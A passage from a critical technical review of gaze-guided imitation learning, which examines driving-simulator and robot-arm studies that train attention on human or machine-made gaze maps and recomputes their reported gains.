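They then recorded seven licensed drivers in a virtual-reality version of CARLA, using a headset with a built-in eye tracker. Motion sickness and recording faults left 17 usable routes, or about 70 minutes. Software removed the saccades, and each attention map combined the fixations from the previous 15 seconds. The headset reports gaze as a point in the three-dimensional virtual world, so an old fixation on a stop sign still lands on the sign after the car has moved. But a car at 30 km/h covers 125 meters in 15 seconds,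 and an old fixation on a pedestrian marks a spot the pedestrian has since left.

The training loss, called a triplet loss, compares three versions of each image. The original is *x*. The copy *x*⁺ has a blur over everything the driver ignored, and the copy *x*⁻ has the same kind of blur over whatever the driver looked at. Writing *d* for the distance between the network's internal features for two images, the loss is

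$$\mathcal L_{triplet} = \max\big(d(x, x^{+}) - d(x, x^{-}) + \alpha,\; 0\big).$$

Minimizing the loss moves the features of the original closer to those of *x*⁺ and further from those of *x*⁻. Blurring the ignored regions should therefore change the features little, and blurring the watched regions should change them more, by at least the margin α. If α is 1, the first blur shifts the features by 0.4 and the second shifts them by 0.9, the loss is 0.4 − 0.9 + 1 = 0.5. Training continues until the gap between the two shifts reaches 1.

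Biswas and colleagues argue that this makes the policy independent of whatever the driver did not look at, but the formula guarantees less than that. In the example of the car with the brake light on its dashboard, if blurring the light shifts the features by 2 and blurring the pedestrian shifts them by 3, the loss is already zero even though the network still relies heavily on the light. The network can therefore keep using things the driver followed in peripheral vision, but also confounders. An advantage over matching maps is that the loss acts on how the network responds to a changed image, so a network can't satisfy it just by displaying a different attention map.

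### Better driving without a closer match

Biswas and colleagues fine-tuned LBC in several ways and tested each version on 36 routes. They scored driving as the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a factor between 0 and 1 that shrinks with each infraction, so a perfect driver scores 100. They also measured the overlap between the regions that mattered in the blur test and the regions people looked at, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (identical).

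| Recordings used for fine-tuning | Loss | Driving score | Overlap with human gaze |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original LBC) | | 7.01 | 0.13 |
| Human drives | gaze only | 0.42 | 0.22 |
| Human drives | actions and gaze | 4.82 | 0.19 |
| Human and autopilot drives | actions only | 7.81 | 0.12 |
| Human and autopilot drives | actions and gaze | 9.61 | 0.18 |
| Autopilot drives with rule-made gaze | actions and gaze | 10.76 | 0.13 |

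The fair test of gaze compares two versions that used the same recordings and differed only in the gaze loss. The version with the gaze loss scored 9.61 out of 100, and the one without it scored 7.81. That is a relative gain of 23%, but only 1.8 points. Over 36 routes, a single route going from 0 to 65 would account for all of it, and Biswas and colleagues report no repeated training runs. Every version also drove poorly. The researchers kept LBC because stronger networks needed about a hundred times more data.

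The version with the highest overlap with human gaze hardly drove at all, probably because fine-tuning on a small set of human drives with no action loss erased what LBC had learned. The version that drove best overlapped with human gaze no more than the original network did.

That best version learned from gaze generated by a short program. The program chose an object in the scene, held the simulated gaze there for a while, then moved on, usually to the top item present on a fixed list: lead vehicle, pedestrian, stop sign, traffic light, vanishing point, oncoming vehicle. Biswas and colleagues think this beat real gaze because it is a cleaner signal of what matters, and they may be right. But the artificial gaze came with autopilot drives, which resemble LBC's original training data, unlike the human drives that came with the real gaze. No version was trained on those same autopilot drives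 without the gaze loss, so nobody can tell how much of the 10.76 the artificial gaze contributed.

They also did not try blurring random regions. Adding blur is a common way to make training images more varied, and it might have helped LBC regardless of which regions were blurred.

### GABRIL's 8 points

Banayeeanzade and colleagues extended GABRIL from Atari games to the CARLA driving simulator. GABRIL's loss penalizes the squared difference between the network's activation map and the gaze mask. They picked the 10 tasks that seemed most likely to cause causal confusion from the 44 driving tasks in the Bench2Drive benchmark, and recorded 20 demonstrations of each, 71 minutes in all. They weighted the gaze term at 0.0001, compared with 10 for Atari.

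The GABRIL paper reports that its method improved on behavior cloning "by 8.2%" on seen routes and 8.5% on unseen ones, but these figures are points on the 100-point driving score. On seen routes, behavior cloning scored 49.68 and GABRIL 57.90, a relative gain of about 17%. On unseen routes, where weather and lighting also differed, the scores were 17.03 and 25.55, a relative gain of about 50%.

The drop from seen to unseen routes was nearly the same for behavior cloning (32.7 points) and GABRIL (32.4), because GABRIL's gains were about equal on both. GABRIL lost a smaller share of its score on seen routes (56% against 66%), but it doesn't look like a policy that has stopped relying on the wrong things. GRIL, which predicts the gaze point as an extra output, is a better candidate for such a policy. It scored the same as behavior cloning on seen routes (49.59) and 8 points higher on unseen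 ones (25.27), though a method that only regularizes could do that too.

On unseen routes the three best gaze methods scored almost the same, with GABRIL at 25.55, AGIL at 25.44 and GRIL at 25.27. The abstract's claim that GABRIL improved on behavior cloning by 76% more than the next best method matches only the results on seen routes, where GABRIL gained 8.2 points and the contrastive loss of Biswas and colleagues gained 4.7. On unseen routes the contrastive loss gained only one point. These figures all come from one trained network per method and a sample of 40 routes, so small differences mean very little.

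Banayeeanzade and colleagues also show attention maps from a left turn at a junction. GABRIL's map covers the oncoming cars and the traffic light ahead, while the map from behavior cloning covers the traffic lights to the side. They call the latter a clear sign of causal confusion. But GABRIL's loss trains this map directly, so the map is weak evidence of what the driving depended on. The blur test that Biswas and colleagues used would be more informative.

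### Replacing the driver's eyes

If a short list of rules can replace gaze, a model that can interpret street scenes might do better. *AutoFocus-IL* (Gong, Bahrani and colleagues, 2025) tested this on GABRIL's recordings. It ignored the gaze data and used a vision-language model, which takes images and text and produces text, to identify what mattered.

Their pipeline first gives the model sample frames from a demonstration. The model summarizes the task and its risks and lists objects that could appear. A separate detection program finds those objects in every frame and tracks them across frames. The software then cuts the recording into segments in which the same set of objects stays in view.

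For the first frame of each stretch, the vision-language model receives the image, the summary, the tracked objects and the action the human driver took. It then selects the objects that were important for that action. For example, it should select a pedestrian stepping into the road but not one walking along the sidewalk. Because the model is given the driver's action, its selection resembles an explanation after the fact, and in that respect is closer to a mark made by hand than to a glance.

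The choice then holds for the whole stretch, which is dangerous. If the pedestrian on the sidewalk turns and steps off the curb while the set of visible objects stays the same, the map still marks that pedestrian as irrelevant. Gong and colleagues acknowledge this problem.

Finally, they place a Gaussian bump on the center μ of each selected object *i*, in the current frame and the four before it. At pixel *p* the unscaled map is

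$$\bar g_t(p) = \sum_{k=0}^{4} \alpha^{k} \sum_i \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert p-\mu^{(i)}_{t-k}\rVert^2}{2\gamma^2\beta^{-2k}}\right).$$

With their driving settings (α = 0.7, β = 0.8, γ = 15), a bump from the current frame has a standard deviation of 15 pixels in an image 320 pixels wide. A bump from four frames ago is about a quarter as high and has a standard deviation of 37 pixels. Rescaling the sum of the bumps to between 0 and 1 gives the map *g*. GABRIL makes its map from gaze points in much the same way, but it also includes future frames and barely widens the older bumps.

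The loss is different from GABRIL's. With ψ for the activations of the last convolutional layer and ⊙ for multiplication pixel by pixel, Gong and colleagues minimize

$$\mathcal L = \mathcal L_{BC} + \lambda \left\lVert (1-g)\odot \psi^2(o) \right\rVert_2 .$$

This loss does not penalize activity where the map is 1 and fully penalizes activity where the map is 0. It therefore suppresses activity outside the selected objects but does not constrain how the network distributes its attention among them, whereas GABRIL's loss requires the network to reproduce the shape of the map. Part of the penalty is also ordinary regularization, since the second term would still penalize large activations if the map were the same everywhere.

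### What the machine-made maps won

Gong and colleagues compared AutoFocus-IL with methods trained on human gaze. They tested the methods on the 10 training routes and on 10 held-out routes, with and without icons showing the previous action along the top of the image. The table gives driving scores, each averaged over 20 drives.

| Method | Source of map | Seen | Unseen | Seen, icons | Unseen, icons |
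|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior cloning | none | 47.83 | 12.20 | 32.77 | 8.83 |
| Gaze-modulated dropout | human gaze | 39.46 | 11.87 | 32.51 | 9.19 |
| GRIL | human gaze | 50.08 | 21.93 | 44.31 | 16.62 |
| AGIL | human gaze | 53.89 | 28.71 | 33.90 | 21.87 |
| GABRIL | human gaze | 55.23 | 19.94 | 40.66 | 19.72 |
| AutoFocus-IL without smoothing over time | model | 49.83 | 16.04 | 34.93 | 12.55 |
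| AutoFocus-IL | model | 62.36 | 30.17 | 44.73 | 26.76 |

AutoFocus-IL came first in all four conditions. According to the paper's text, it led the best gaze method by a little over 2.2 points on seen routes and 1.7 on unseen ones, but the values in the paper's chart, reproduced in the table, give leads of 7.1 and 1.5. The standard error of AutoFocus-IL's score on unseen routes is 2.8, so a 1.5-point lead over AGIL is no evidence that either is better. The 7.1-point lead on seen routes is more promising but could still be due to chance.

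The advantage over behavior cloning is much better supported. The paper reports a 104% improvement, but this is an average of four percentage gains, and the unseen routes dominate it because behavior cloning scored so low there. Averaging the scores instead gives 41.0 against 25.4 for behavior cloning, which is still a large gain of 61%.

Removing the older frames from the map lowered AutoFocus-IL's score on unseen routes by 14 points, several times the standard error and nearly ten times its lead over AGIL. Without this smoothing, its average over the four conditions falls to 28.3, below GRIL, AGIL and GABRIL. So how the researchers built the map mattered far more than the difference between the best human and machine results. Gong and colleagues think the older frames help by filling in for objects that the detector misses. Alternatively, smoothing may help by making the map broader, so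 that it suppresses less of the road. Testing a single-frame map with wider bumps would distinguish the two explanations.

How a method uses gaze matters just as much. The gaze methods in the table trained on the same recordings, yet their scores on unseen routes range from 11.87 to 28.71. AutoFocus-IL changed both the map and the loss, so it is hard to tell whether the vision-language model's maps are better than human gaze. Testing human gaze with AutoFocus-IL's loss, or AutoFocus-IL's maps with GABRIL's loss, would have separated the two changes, but Gong and colleagues report neither combination.

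The icons test whether the maps led the network to use better evidence. With the icons added, AutoFocus-IL's score fell by 17.6 points on seen routes and behavior cloning's fell by 15.1. On unseen routes, both fell by 3.4. AutoFocus-IL started from higher scores, so its percentage losses were smaller (28% against 31% on seen routes, and 11% against 28% on unseen routes). But most of its advantage was already there without the icons. GRIL lost only 5.8 points on seen routes.

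As in the Atari tests, Gong and colleagues drew these icons onto existing recordings, so the drivers had apparently never seen them. The icons sit along the top edge of the image, so a map with a fixed blob over the road ahead would exclude them, but Gong and colleagues did not test such a map.

### A carrot and a pot

Gong and colleagues also tested AutoFocus-IL on a real WidowX robot arm, which had to lift a carrot or pull a pot. They ran each task with and without irrelevant objects in the background, and trained a separate policy on 100 demonstrations for each of the four settings.

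| Task | AutoFocus-IL | Behavior cloning |
|---|---|---|
| Lift carrot | 7/10 | 5/10 |
| Lift carrot, cluttered background | 7/10 | 1/10 |
| Pull pot | 8/10 | 2/10 |
| Pull pot, cluttered background | 6/10 | 0/10 |

With only ten trials per setting, the difference between 7 and 5 successes on the plain carrot task could easily be chance. Across both tasks, clutter reduced behavior cloning from 7 successes in 20 to 1, and AutoFocus-IL only from 15 to 13. This is better evidence than the icons in CARLA that the maps kept the policy from relying on irrelevant things. But the trials compared AutoFocus-IL only with plain behavior cloning, not with a gaze-trained policy or one regularized in another way, so they can't show whether the content of the maps was responsible.

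Gong and colleagues describe the maps as needing "zero human effort", which is a slight exaggeration for the robot arm. The general detector couldn't find the robot's gripper, so they had to fine-tune a second one.

### Can the human be left out?

In CARLA, maps made without eye tracking can probably replace human gaze, at least for now. AutoFocus-IL at least equaled every gaze method, and the rule-made gaze in the earlier experiment was competitive with real gaze. *Guiding Attention in End-to-End Driving Models* (2024) adds a case with far more data. Its attention loss uses maps of important kinds of objects and needs no eye tracking. The network learned from 55 hours of driving, then drove in a town and weather it had never encountered. The loss raised its driving score from 36.5 to 58.2, according to the paper's poster. Its success rate hardly changed (70% to 73%), so the gain came mainly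 from fewer infractions.

Models can substitute for human gaze data in part, it may be, because they already pick out similar parts of a scene. *Emergent Goal-Directed Attention in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that off-the-shelf models with no training on gaze predict where people look when searching a scene, even when the target is absent. The paper suggests driving as a use but cautions that this would need testing on moving scenes.

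Driving may also be an unusually easy case for replacing human gaze with maps made by a model, because most of what matters on a road has a name and a detector can find it. Human gaze should be more useful where the relevant evidence is hard to name or only experts can find it.

A middle way is for software to propose and a person to decide. *Focus Drive* (Liu, Ke and colleagues, 2026) trained a vision-language model to name the object that matters and point to its place in the image before planning a path. A typical output names a red traffic light, refers to one cell of a 34-by-60 grid over the camera image, states a plan to slow down, and lists eight future positions covering four seconds. Referring to the cell also feeds that cell's visual features back into the model, so they are available while it writes the plan.

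A risk calculation and another vision-language model picked out candidate scenes and objects. One annotator then checked the candidates, corrected the descriptions and marked the locations by hand. These labels cover 13.1% of the training scenes. Liu and colleagues also trained a version of the model to predict recorded driver gaze, and it did better than earlier systems on most measures. The planner was never trained on gaze and learned what matters in a scene from the annotator's labels.

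The test was NAVSIM, a benchmark built from recordings of real driving. Its score runs up to 100 and combines collision avoidance, staying on the road, comfort and progress. After supervised training, FocusDrive scored 88.9, against 87.6 for a version that reasoned in words without pointing. Further training with reinforcement learning raised the scores to 91.1 and 90.2. The gain from pointing is small, about one point, but it is easier to believe than a similar gain over 20 drives in CARLA because it was measured over 12,146 test scenes.

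Writing the object's coordinates as text raised the score to 88.2, about half of the first gain. Pointing to a grid cell gave 88.6, and extra training at matching objects to cells brought it to 88.9. When Liu and colleagues kept the pointing but replaced the visual features at the chosen cell with a generic code for its location, the score fell to 88.6. So the planner seems to make some use of the cell's visual features as well as its location.

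The gain could also come partly from pointing acting as a signal to brake, whatever the model points at. The plan involves slowing down in 89% of the labeled scenes, and the model's output determines whether it points at anything. Moving the pointer to an irrelevant cell and checking whether the plan changes would settle this, as would training on deliberately wrong cells, but Liu and colleagues report neither test.

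### Real roads

Neither FocusDrive nor any of the CARLA policies has steered a real car. NAVSIM's scenes come from real roads, but the other vehicles follow their recorded paths regardless of what the planner does.

The closest evidence to a road test is a pilot described in *From Laboratory to Road* (2026), which measured the error of wearable eye trackers from controlled indoor conditions through to real driving. The paper recommends treating gaze as an uncertain region when deciding which object the driver was looking at, because the tracker isn't precise enough to identify a single point. This would blur the human maps further, but the detector behind a machine-made map would also miss more objects on real streets. It is unknown which kind of map would degrade more, so the near tie between AGIL and AutoFocus-IL on unseen routes in CARLA is a poor guide to how they would compare on a road.

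## Robot arms trained to attend where the operator looked

Gong and colleagues' small robot-arm trials left open whether it mattered what their maps highlighted. GazeAct, published by Pani and colleagues in October 2026, is a much larger test. It uses gaze from the robot's operators, runs 100 trials of each policy on each task, and includes policies trained on deliberately wrong maps.

These policies are vision-language-action models, large pretrained networks that take camera images and a written instruction and output robot actions. When the instruction is to place a red pill in a pill case, for example, the pill covers a tiny part of the image, and nothing in ordinary training marks it as important. The network has to infer its importance from the recorded movements. It may instead learn the arm's usual path, or rely on objects that happened to be nearby in every demonstration.

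### Gaze on the robot's own camera feed

Twenty people recorded 15 demonstrations of each of 40 tasks with ALOHA, a two-armed robot that a person controls remotely. This produced 12,000 demonstrations of about 30 seconds each, or roughly 100 hours. Operators watched the robot's camera feed on a screen with an eye tracker that sampled their gaze 300 times a second. Hardware signals started and stopped the gaze and robot recordings together, and synchronized clocks matched each gaze sample to the nearest camera frame.

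This setup avoids two of the problems with driving data. Each gaze point is already a position in the robot's image, so researchers don't have to map a glance through a windshield onto a camera's view. The operator's screen also shows only what the robot's cameras capture. Peripheral vision is still a problem, because an operator can follow the gripper on the screen while looking at the pill.

The operator sees only one camera view at a time, switching between a fixed camera above the table and a camera on each wrist. The policy receives all three images at once, so two of them always lack recorded gaze.

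### Moving a gaze point between cameras

Pani and colleagues fill this gap mainly with geometry. They calibrate the cameras beforehand, which gives each camera's optical properties (a matrix *K*) and its position relative to the robot. Suppose the operator looks at pixel (*u*, *v*) in the source view *s*, and the surface there is at depth *z*. The point's location **X** in space, and its pixel **x′** in a target view *t*, are

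$$\mathbf X = z\,K_s^{-1}\begin{bmatrix}u\\ v\\ 1\end{bmatrix}, \qquad \mathbf x' \sim K_t\,(R\,\mathbf X + \mathbf b).$$

Here *R* and **b** are the rotation and shift from one camera to the other, and ∼ means dividing by the third coordinate to get a pixel. Small errors in the depth or in the position of a wrist camera can move the estimated point off a small object. A program called LightGlue therefore corrects the point by looking for matching visual details near it.

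An annotator checked 300 frames by hand. Geometry alone missed the right place by 2.57 patches on average, and the correction reduced the error to 1.36. On the 16-by-16 grid usual for these models, 1.36 patches is about a twelfth of the image's width, which is close enough for a large object like a rice cooker but not for a small one like a pill.

In the five tasks where Pani and colleagues measured it, the transfer failed for 29% of right-wrist targets and 21% of left-wrist targets. When the transfer fails, the method uses a map centered on the middle of the image. This is an odd choice, because the transfer can fail because the point lies outside the target image. That view should then have no target, but each view's map has to add up to 1, so the policy learns to attend to the middle of a view that may contain nothing relevant. Skipping the gaze loss for that view would avoid this.

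### A loss on one layer of attention

The gaze points become a heatmap and then a share of gaze *G<sub>j</sub>* for each patch *j*. The model's map comes from the last layer that combines vision and language. The network condenses the instruction into a single vector *q*, called a query, and compares it with a vector *k<sub>j</sub>*, called a key, for each patch:

$$S_j = \frac{\exp(q\cdot k_j/\sqrt d)}{\sum_m \exp(q\cdot k_m/\sqrt d)},$$

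where *d* is the length of the vectors. Patches whose keys fit the instruction get more weight. Training adds the KL divergence between *G* and *S*, times a weight λ, to the usual action loss.

After training, the policy needs only images, the instruction and the robot's joint and gripper readings. *Gaze2Act* (Zuo, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead feeds a person's gaze to the policy while it runs, because words often aren't enough to specify one of several similar objects.

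The gaze loss controls how the instruction attends to the image, but the robot's movements may depend on different information. In π0, a widely used model of this type, the part that produces actions has its own attention to the image patches, which the loss does not constrain directly. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) suggests that this difference matters. It describes an attempt to make policies follow instructions by penalizing attention from actions to the image. The penalty raised the share of attention on language above 90% in every model, but in π0 and its successor π0.5 this did not ensure that the instruction controlled the action.

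### Eighteen tasks, in familiar and altered scenes

Pani and colleagues trained π0.5 with and without the gaze loss on the same demonstrations, then tested both versions on 18 tasks. Half of the 100 trials per task used the setup from the demonstrations. The other half kept the same instruction but changed the scene, for example by moving the cup and plate, changing how nearby objects looked, or adding new distractors.

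| Policy | Familiar scenes | Altered scenes | Drop under shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without gaze | 55.8% | 40.3% | 15.5 points |
| With gaze | 66.8% | 50.3% | 16.5 points |

Overall success rose from 48.1% to 58.6%, with gains on every task, from 3 points for hitting a nail with a hammer to 25 for placing a cup on a plate. With 1,800 trials per policy, random variation between trials can't explain a gap this large, but variation between training runs might explain some of it, since Pani and colleagues report no repeated runs.

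OpenVLA, a different vision-language-action model, also improved, from 45.2% to 55.7% on six tasks. In LIBERO-Spatial, a simulated benchmark in which a robot must find a bowl in various places, success rose from 57.9% to 69.6%. The gaze data for that test came from people who only watched recordings of the task, so it seems that gaze can be useful even when it doesn't come from the operator.

Gaze barely changed how much scores fell when the scene was altered, though. It added 11 points in familiar scenes and 10 in altered ones, so the policy became better at the tasks but remained about as sensitive to scene changes. The drop was smaller with gaze in eight tasks, larger in eight and the same in two. As a share of the familiar-scene score, the overall drop shrank slightly, from 28% to 25%.

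Gaze may still have improved robustness. The difference between the two drops has a standard error of about 3 points, so the trials could have missed a real reduction of around 5 points. The trials also mix different kinds of change, which Pani and colleagues don't report separately. A policy that had stopped relying on the wrong cues should cope better with a distractor, but it could still fail to reach a cup in an unfamiliar place. If gaze helped only with distractors, the averages might not show it.

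The choice of loss may be part of the reason, since KL divergence is lenient about extra attention on a distraction.

### Wrong maps made the robot worse

On six of the tasks, Pani and colleagues replaced the recorded gaze with other maps and trained the policy again.

| Attention target | Average success |
|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 59.5% |
| Uniform map | 49.5% |
| Central map | 55.5% |
| Map from a "saliency" model | 67.2% |
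| Recorded gaze | 73.5% |

The content of the map matters here, unlike in visual question answering, where random maps have worked as well as human ones. Uniform and central maps both lowered the average success rate, but they should have raised it if the gaze loss helped only as generic regularization. The loss also probably changed more than the displayed map, because changing its target moved the success rate by as much as 24 points.

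But a uniform map is not a neutral control, because it pushes the policy to spread its attention evenly over the table, the walls and the cup, which makes the cup harder to pick up. Its failure shows that a bad attention target hurts performance, but not that a good one has to come from human gaze.

For the "saliency" result, Pani and colleagues cite the Global-Local Correlation network (GLC), which predicts where a person wearing a camera is looking, so the comparison is between recorded and predicted human gaze. Predicted gaze improved all six tasks and provided 7.7 of the 14 points gained with recorded gaze. Recorded gaze did better on every task, which is decent evidence that the eye tracker supplied information the predictor missed. These six tasks somewhat overstate the benefit of gaze, since the average gain on the other twelve was under 9 points.

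Pani and colleagues did not try two other controls that would have been harder to beat. One is gaze shuffled between moments of the same task, which GABRIL's Atari tests also lacked. The other is an outline of the objects named in the instruction. An operator told to put a cup on a plate presumably looks mostly at the cup and the plate, and a segmentation program can find both. If outlines worked as well as gaze, there would be little reason to record the operator's gaze.

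### A narrow range for the loss weight

The gain also depends on giving the gaze loss a small weight. At λ = 0.001, average success on the six tasks was 73.5%. At 0.01 it was 58.0%, slightly below the 59.5% baseline, and at 10 it was 38.0%.

Increasing the gaze loss weight tenfold therefore erased the benefit. Pani and colleagues reasonably conclude that gaze works best as soft supervision. The result also suggests that the gaze maps leave out things the policy needs. If the maps marked all the useful evidence and nothing else, following them more closely should not be so harmful, although a strong gaze loss can also do damage by outweighing the action loss. The best weight may differ for another robot, and finding it takes a lot of work, since each value tested here required 600 trials on a physical robot. Pani and colleagues don't say which weight they used for the wrong maps, and a weaker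 loss might have made those maps less harmful.

### The same loss without an eye tracker

Recording 100 hours of gaze is expensive, and the existing large robot datasets contain none. *Gaze-Regularized Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (Pani and Yang, March 2026) had already used nearly the same loss on existing demonstrations, with gaze predicted by GLC, the model that later served as a control for GazeAct. GLC takes a short clip from one camera and outputs a heatmap for each frame. Pani and Yang averaged the heatmaps over earlier and later frames, much as GABRIL does with gaze points.

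GLC never receives the instruction, so when the same scene appears with two different instructions, only the movement in the clip can indicate which object matters. Pani and Yang argue that this movement is enough, and they report that GLC's predictions for the same kind of scene differ between tasks. They also recorded where people looked while watching simulation videos and compared the 32 regions viewed most with GLC's top 32. The area the two sets shared was 68.6% of the total area they covered.

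Pani and Yang's abstract gives improvements of 4–12%, meaning percentage points. On the four parts of the LIBERO benchmark, the average success of π0 rose from 82.0% to 90.8%. OpenVLA gained 5.7 points on the same tasks, and π0 gained 4.4 points on two simulated ALOHA tasks. On a real robot, success rose from 32% to 44% for placing a cube, from 64% to 72% for placing a cup, and from 30% to 40% for placing several cups in turn. Pani and Yang don't say how many attempts the real robot made.

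The gains in simulation were uneven. In LIBERO-Spatial, average success rose from 85.9% to 95.5%, but more than half of that gain came from one of the ten bowl locations, next to the plate, where success rose from 50% to 100%. Without that location, the average gain was 5 percentage points. Gaze made the policy worse when the bowl was on the cookie box or in the drawer.

The supplement to *Gaze-Regularized Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* reports controls on LIBERO-Spatial that mostly agree with GazeAct's. Uniform maps cut success to 57.1%. Maps from DeepGaze, which predicts gaze from a single still image, gave 86.3%, hardly better than the baseline. The results for the ten locations average 87.4% rather than 86.3%, but this doesn't change the conclusion. A map of where people generally look was therefore not enough, and the useful information seems to be in how gaze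 follows the task.

Adapting GLC with real gaze recordings brought no further gain, scoring 94.8% against 95.5% without adaptation. Seven of the ten simulated locations were already at 100%, which left little room for better gaze to help. Recorded gaze clearly beat predictions in GazeAct, but GazeAct used the operator's own gaze during each demonstration, whereas the adapted GLC still predicted it.

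Pani and Yang found the same sensitivity to the loss weight, with 90.8% on LIBERO at 0.001, 82.2% at 0.01 and 41.6% at 10. It also mattered where the loss acted. Applying it to attention averaged over all layers, and not just to the last one, gave 87.0% on LIBERO-Spatial. When they instead reduced the detail of the image away from the predicted gaze point, success fell to 78.5%, below the baseline. They suspect that the policy needs the surroundings to judge positions, which would also help explain why a strong gaze loss hurts. (Other designs may cope better with reduced detail: Chuang, Zou and colleagues (2025) built a robot vision system that directs its own gaze and processes images this way.)

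### Attention targets that involve no gaze at all

Two other methods from late 2026 come close to the missing object-outline control. *A3-VLA* (2026) finds the relevant object from the robot's own recordings. An object the robot is about to pick up stays still until contact and then moves, so the method selects image patches that barely change before contact and change a lot afterward. A segmentation program turns these patches into a mask for the whole recording. The method treats patches that change from moment to moment as the robot itself.

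Its main attention loss sets only a minimum. If *C* is the set of patches on the target object, the penalty is

$$\Big[\max\Big(0,\; 0.25 - \sum_{j\in C} S_j\Big)\Big]^2,$$

so the loss disappears once a quarter of the instruction's attention is on the object. The network can distribute the rest as it likes. A similar term links the robot's joint readings to the patches that show the robot, and a third loss brings the features of the target object closer to those of the instruction.

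On VLABench, a simulated benchmark, average success rose from 47% to 64% with π0 and from 41% to 67% with π0.5. Removing the object-attention term from the π0 version lowered its success from 64% to 52%, so that term accounts for much of the gain. In five kitchen tasks on a real arm, success rose from 55% to 76%. *A3-VLA* reports no wrong-map control, and its tasks differ from GazeAct's, so the results don't show which kind of map is better. But the gains are at least as large as those from gaze, so object outlines could quite plausibly replace much of the gaze data.

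Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ActGaze*, get their maps from the policy itself. They first train π0.5 as usual, then blur one small region of the image at a time and measure how much the error in the predicted action grows:

$$r(\text{region}) = \mathcal L_{action}(\text{blurred image}) - \mathcal L_{action}(\text{original image}).$$

A small network learns to predict these scores, and the policy then trains to match its attention to that network's output. On four precise tasks, such as plugging in a 24-pin connector, success rose from 77.0% to 91.5% over 200 trials per policy. The share of the policy's attention that fell on regions annotators had marked as relevant rose from 16.3% to 35.7%.

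If a policy relies on a misleading cue, blurring the cue raises the policy's error, and Zhu and colleagues' method then trains the policy to attend to the cue even more. They acknowledge that biases in the initial policy can persist. Human gaze comes from outside the policy, so it could correct such a mistake. But the method gained 14.5 points without any outside correction, so a policy can evidently benefit a good deal from concentrating on information it already uses. A higher success rate after gaze training is therefore weak evidence that gaze corrected what the policy relied on.

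### Little change in the drop under shift

Each of these projects tested its policies under changed conditions. The table compares the drops in success rate, in percentage points calculated from the published rates.

| Source of the attention target | What changed | Drop, ordinary policy | Drop, attention-trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded gaze | Object positions, appearance, distractors | 15.5 | 16.5 |
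| Predicted gaze | Lighting | 6.6 | 4.6 |
| Predicted gaze | Camera noise | 4.8 | 3.9 |
| Predicted gaze | Wording of the instruction | 6.8 | 5.6 |
| Predicted gaze | One camera blank | 29.6 | 31.2 |
| Object and robot regions | Surface textures | 24.0 | 24.4 |
| Object and robot regions | Image noise | 8.4 | 10.0 |
| Blurring the image | Clutter | 25 | 20 |
| Blurring the image | Lighting | 35 | 40 |

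Attention training reduced the drop in four comparisons and increased it in five. The two 5-point differences in the last rows each represent one trial out of 20.

The evidence for an improvement is strongest for predicted gaze. Pani and Yang report that its advantage over the ordinary policy grew under changed lighting in all three parts of LIBERO they tested. Part of this may be a ceiling effect, since a policy that already succeeds 95% of the time under the original lighting has little room to do better there. However, changed lighting increased failures proportionally more for the gaze-trained policy, by a factor of about 1.9 (from 4.9% of attempts to 9.5%), than for the ordinary policy, by a factor of about 1.5 (from 12.7% to 19.3%).

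Changing the lighting or adding noise is also a poor test of whether a policy relies on the right evidence, because it degrades the cup as much as the background. A better test would use a misleading cue like the Atari icon. The target cup would always stand beside a blue box in the demonstrations, but the box would stand beside a different cup in the test. A policy that had learned to reach for whatever is next to the box would pick up the wrong cup. None of these projects ran such a test.

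## Robots that imitate gaze itself and see through it

A gaze loss leaves the whole image available to the policy, so a robot trained with one could still find the cup by looking for the blue box beside it. A more drastic approach trains the robot to imitate human gaze as well as actions. The robot predicts where a person would look, crops the image around that point, and acts on the crop. Because it predicts gaze, the finished robot needs no eye tracker.

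Kim, Ohmura and Kuniyoshi applied this idea to robot arms in 2020, in *Using human gaze to improve robustness against irrelevant objects in robot manipulation tasks*. An operator wore a headset that showed the view from the robot's stereo camera and recorded the operator's gaze with an eye tracker. In *Memory-based gaze prediction in deep imitation learning for robot manipulation* (2022), the same researchers recount how policies that received whole images failed when several irrelevant objects lay on the table. The researchers argue that gaze picks out the target without any labeling, because it reflects what the operator intends to do.

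Cropping also lets a robot see fine detail with less computation. Kim, Ohmura and Kuniyoshi (2021), in *Gaze-based dual resolution deep imitation learning for high-precision dexterous robot manipulation*, taught a robot to thread a needle. For slow, precise movements, the robot used only a sharp crop around the predicted gaze point, less than 2% of the camera image. For fast movements toward the needle, it used only a shrunken copy of the whole view. It threaded the needle in 13 of 16 trials. Without gaze, it succeeded in 2 of 16 trials using the shrunken image and none using the full-resolution image, even though the latter contained every detail in the crop. The full-resolution version also took 220 hours to train, compared with 8 for the gaze-based version.

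This large gain shows the value of detail, but not of removing distractions. When the researchers used the shrunken view as well as the crop for the slow movements, the robot still threaded the needle 10 times out of 16, which is too close to 13 to show that hiding the surroundings helped.

### What a crop guarantees

Write *g*(*o*) for the gaze point that the robot predicts from image *o*. The action is then

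$$a = \pi\big(\text{crop}(o, g(o)),\; g(o)\big).$$

If someone moves the blue box from one spot outside the crop to another, and the predicted gaze point stays the same, the policy's input is identical and so is its action. An attention loss can't guarantee this, because a patch with a small attention weight can still affect the output.

The gaze predictor sees the whole image, so causal confusion can move from the choice of action to the choice of where to look. If the operator always looked just beside the blue box, the predictor may learn to find the box, and it will then show the policy the wrong cup. A wrong prediction is also harder to recover from here than when gaze is used in a training loss, because the policy can't see what the predictor leaves out. The Atari method in *AGIL* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2018) avoids this by keeping a pathway for the full image, which also lets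 the distractions back in.

### Look, Focus, Act

In *Look, Focus, Act*, Chuang, Zou and colleagues (2025) compromised by having the robot see sharply near the gaze point and coarsely everywhere else.

Their robot has two arms for handling objects and a third that holds a stereo camera. The operator wears a virtual-reality headset that records gaze. Head movements steer the camera, and hand controllers steer the other two arms. Every camera frame carries a number that the headset sends back with the gaze point, so each gaze point can be matched to the right frame despite transmission delays. The researchers recorded 100 demonstrations for each of six simulated tasks, and 60 and 78 for two real-world tasks.

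They tried two ways of predicting gaze. In the two-stage version, a separate network turns a shrunken image into a heatmap with weights *p<sub>j</sub>* at positions **x**<sub>*j*</sub>, and the gaze point is the weighted average position,

$$\hat{\mathbf g} = \sum_j p_j\, \mathbf x_j.$$

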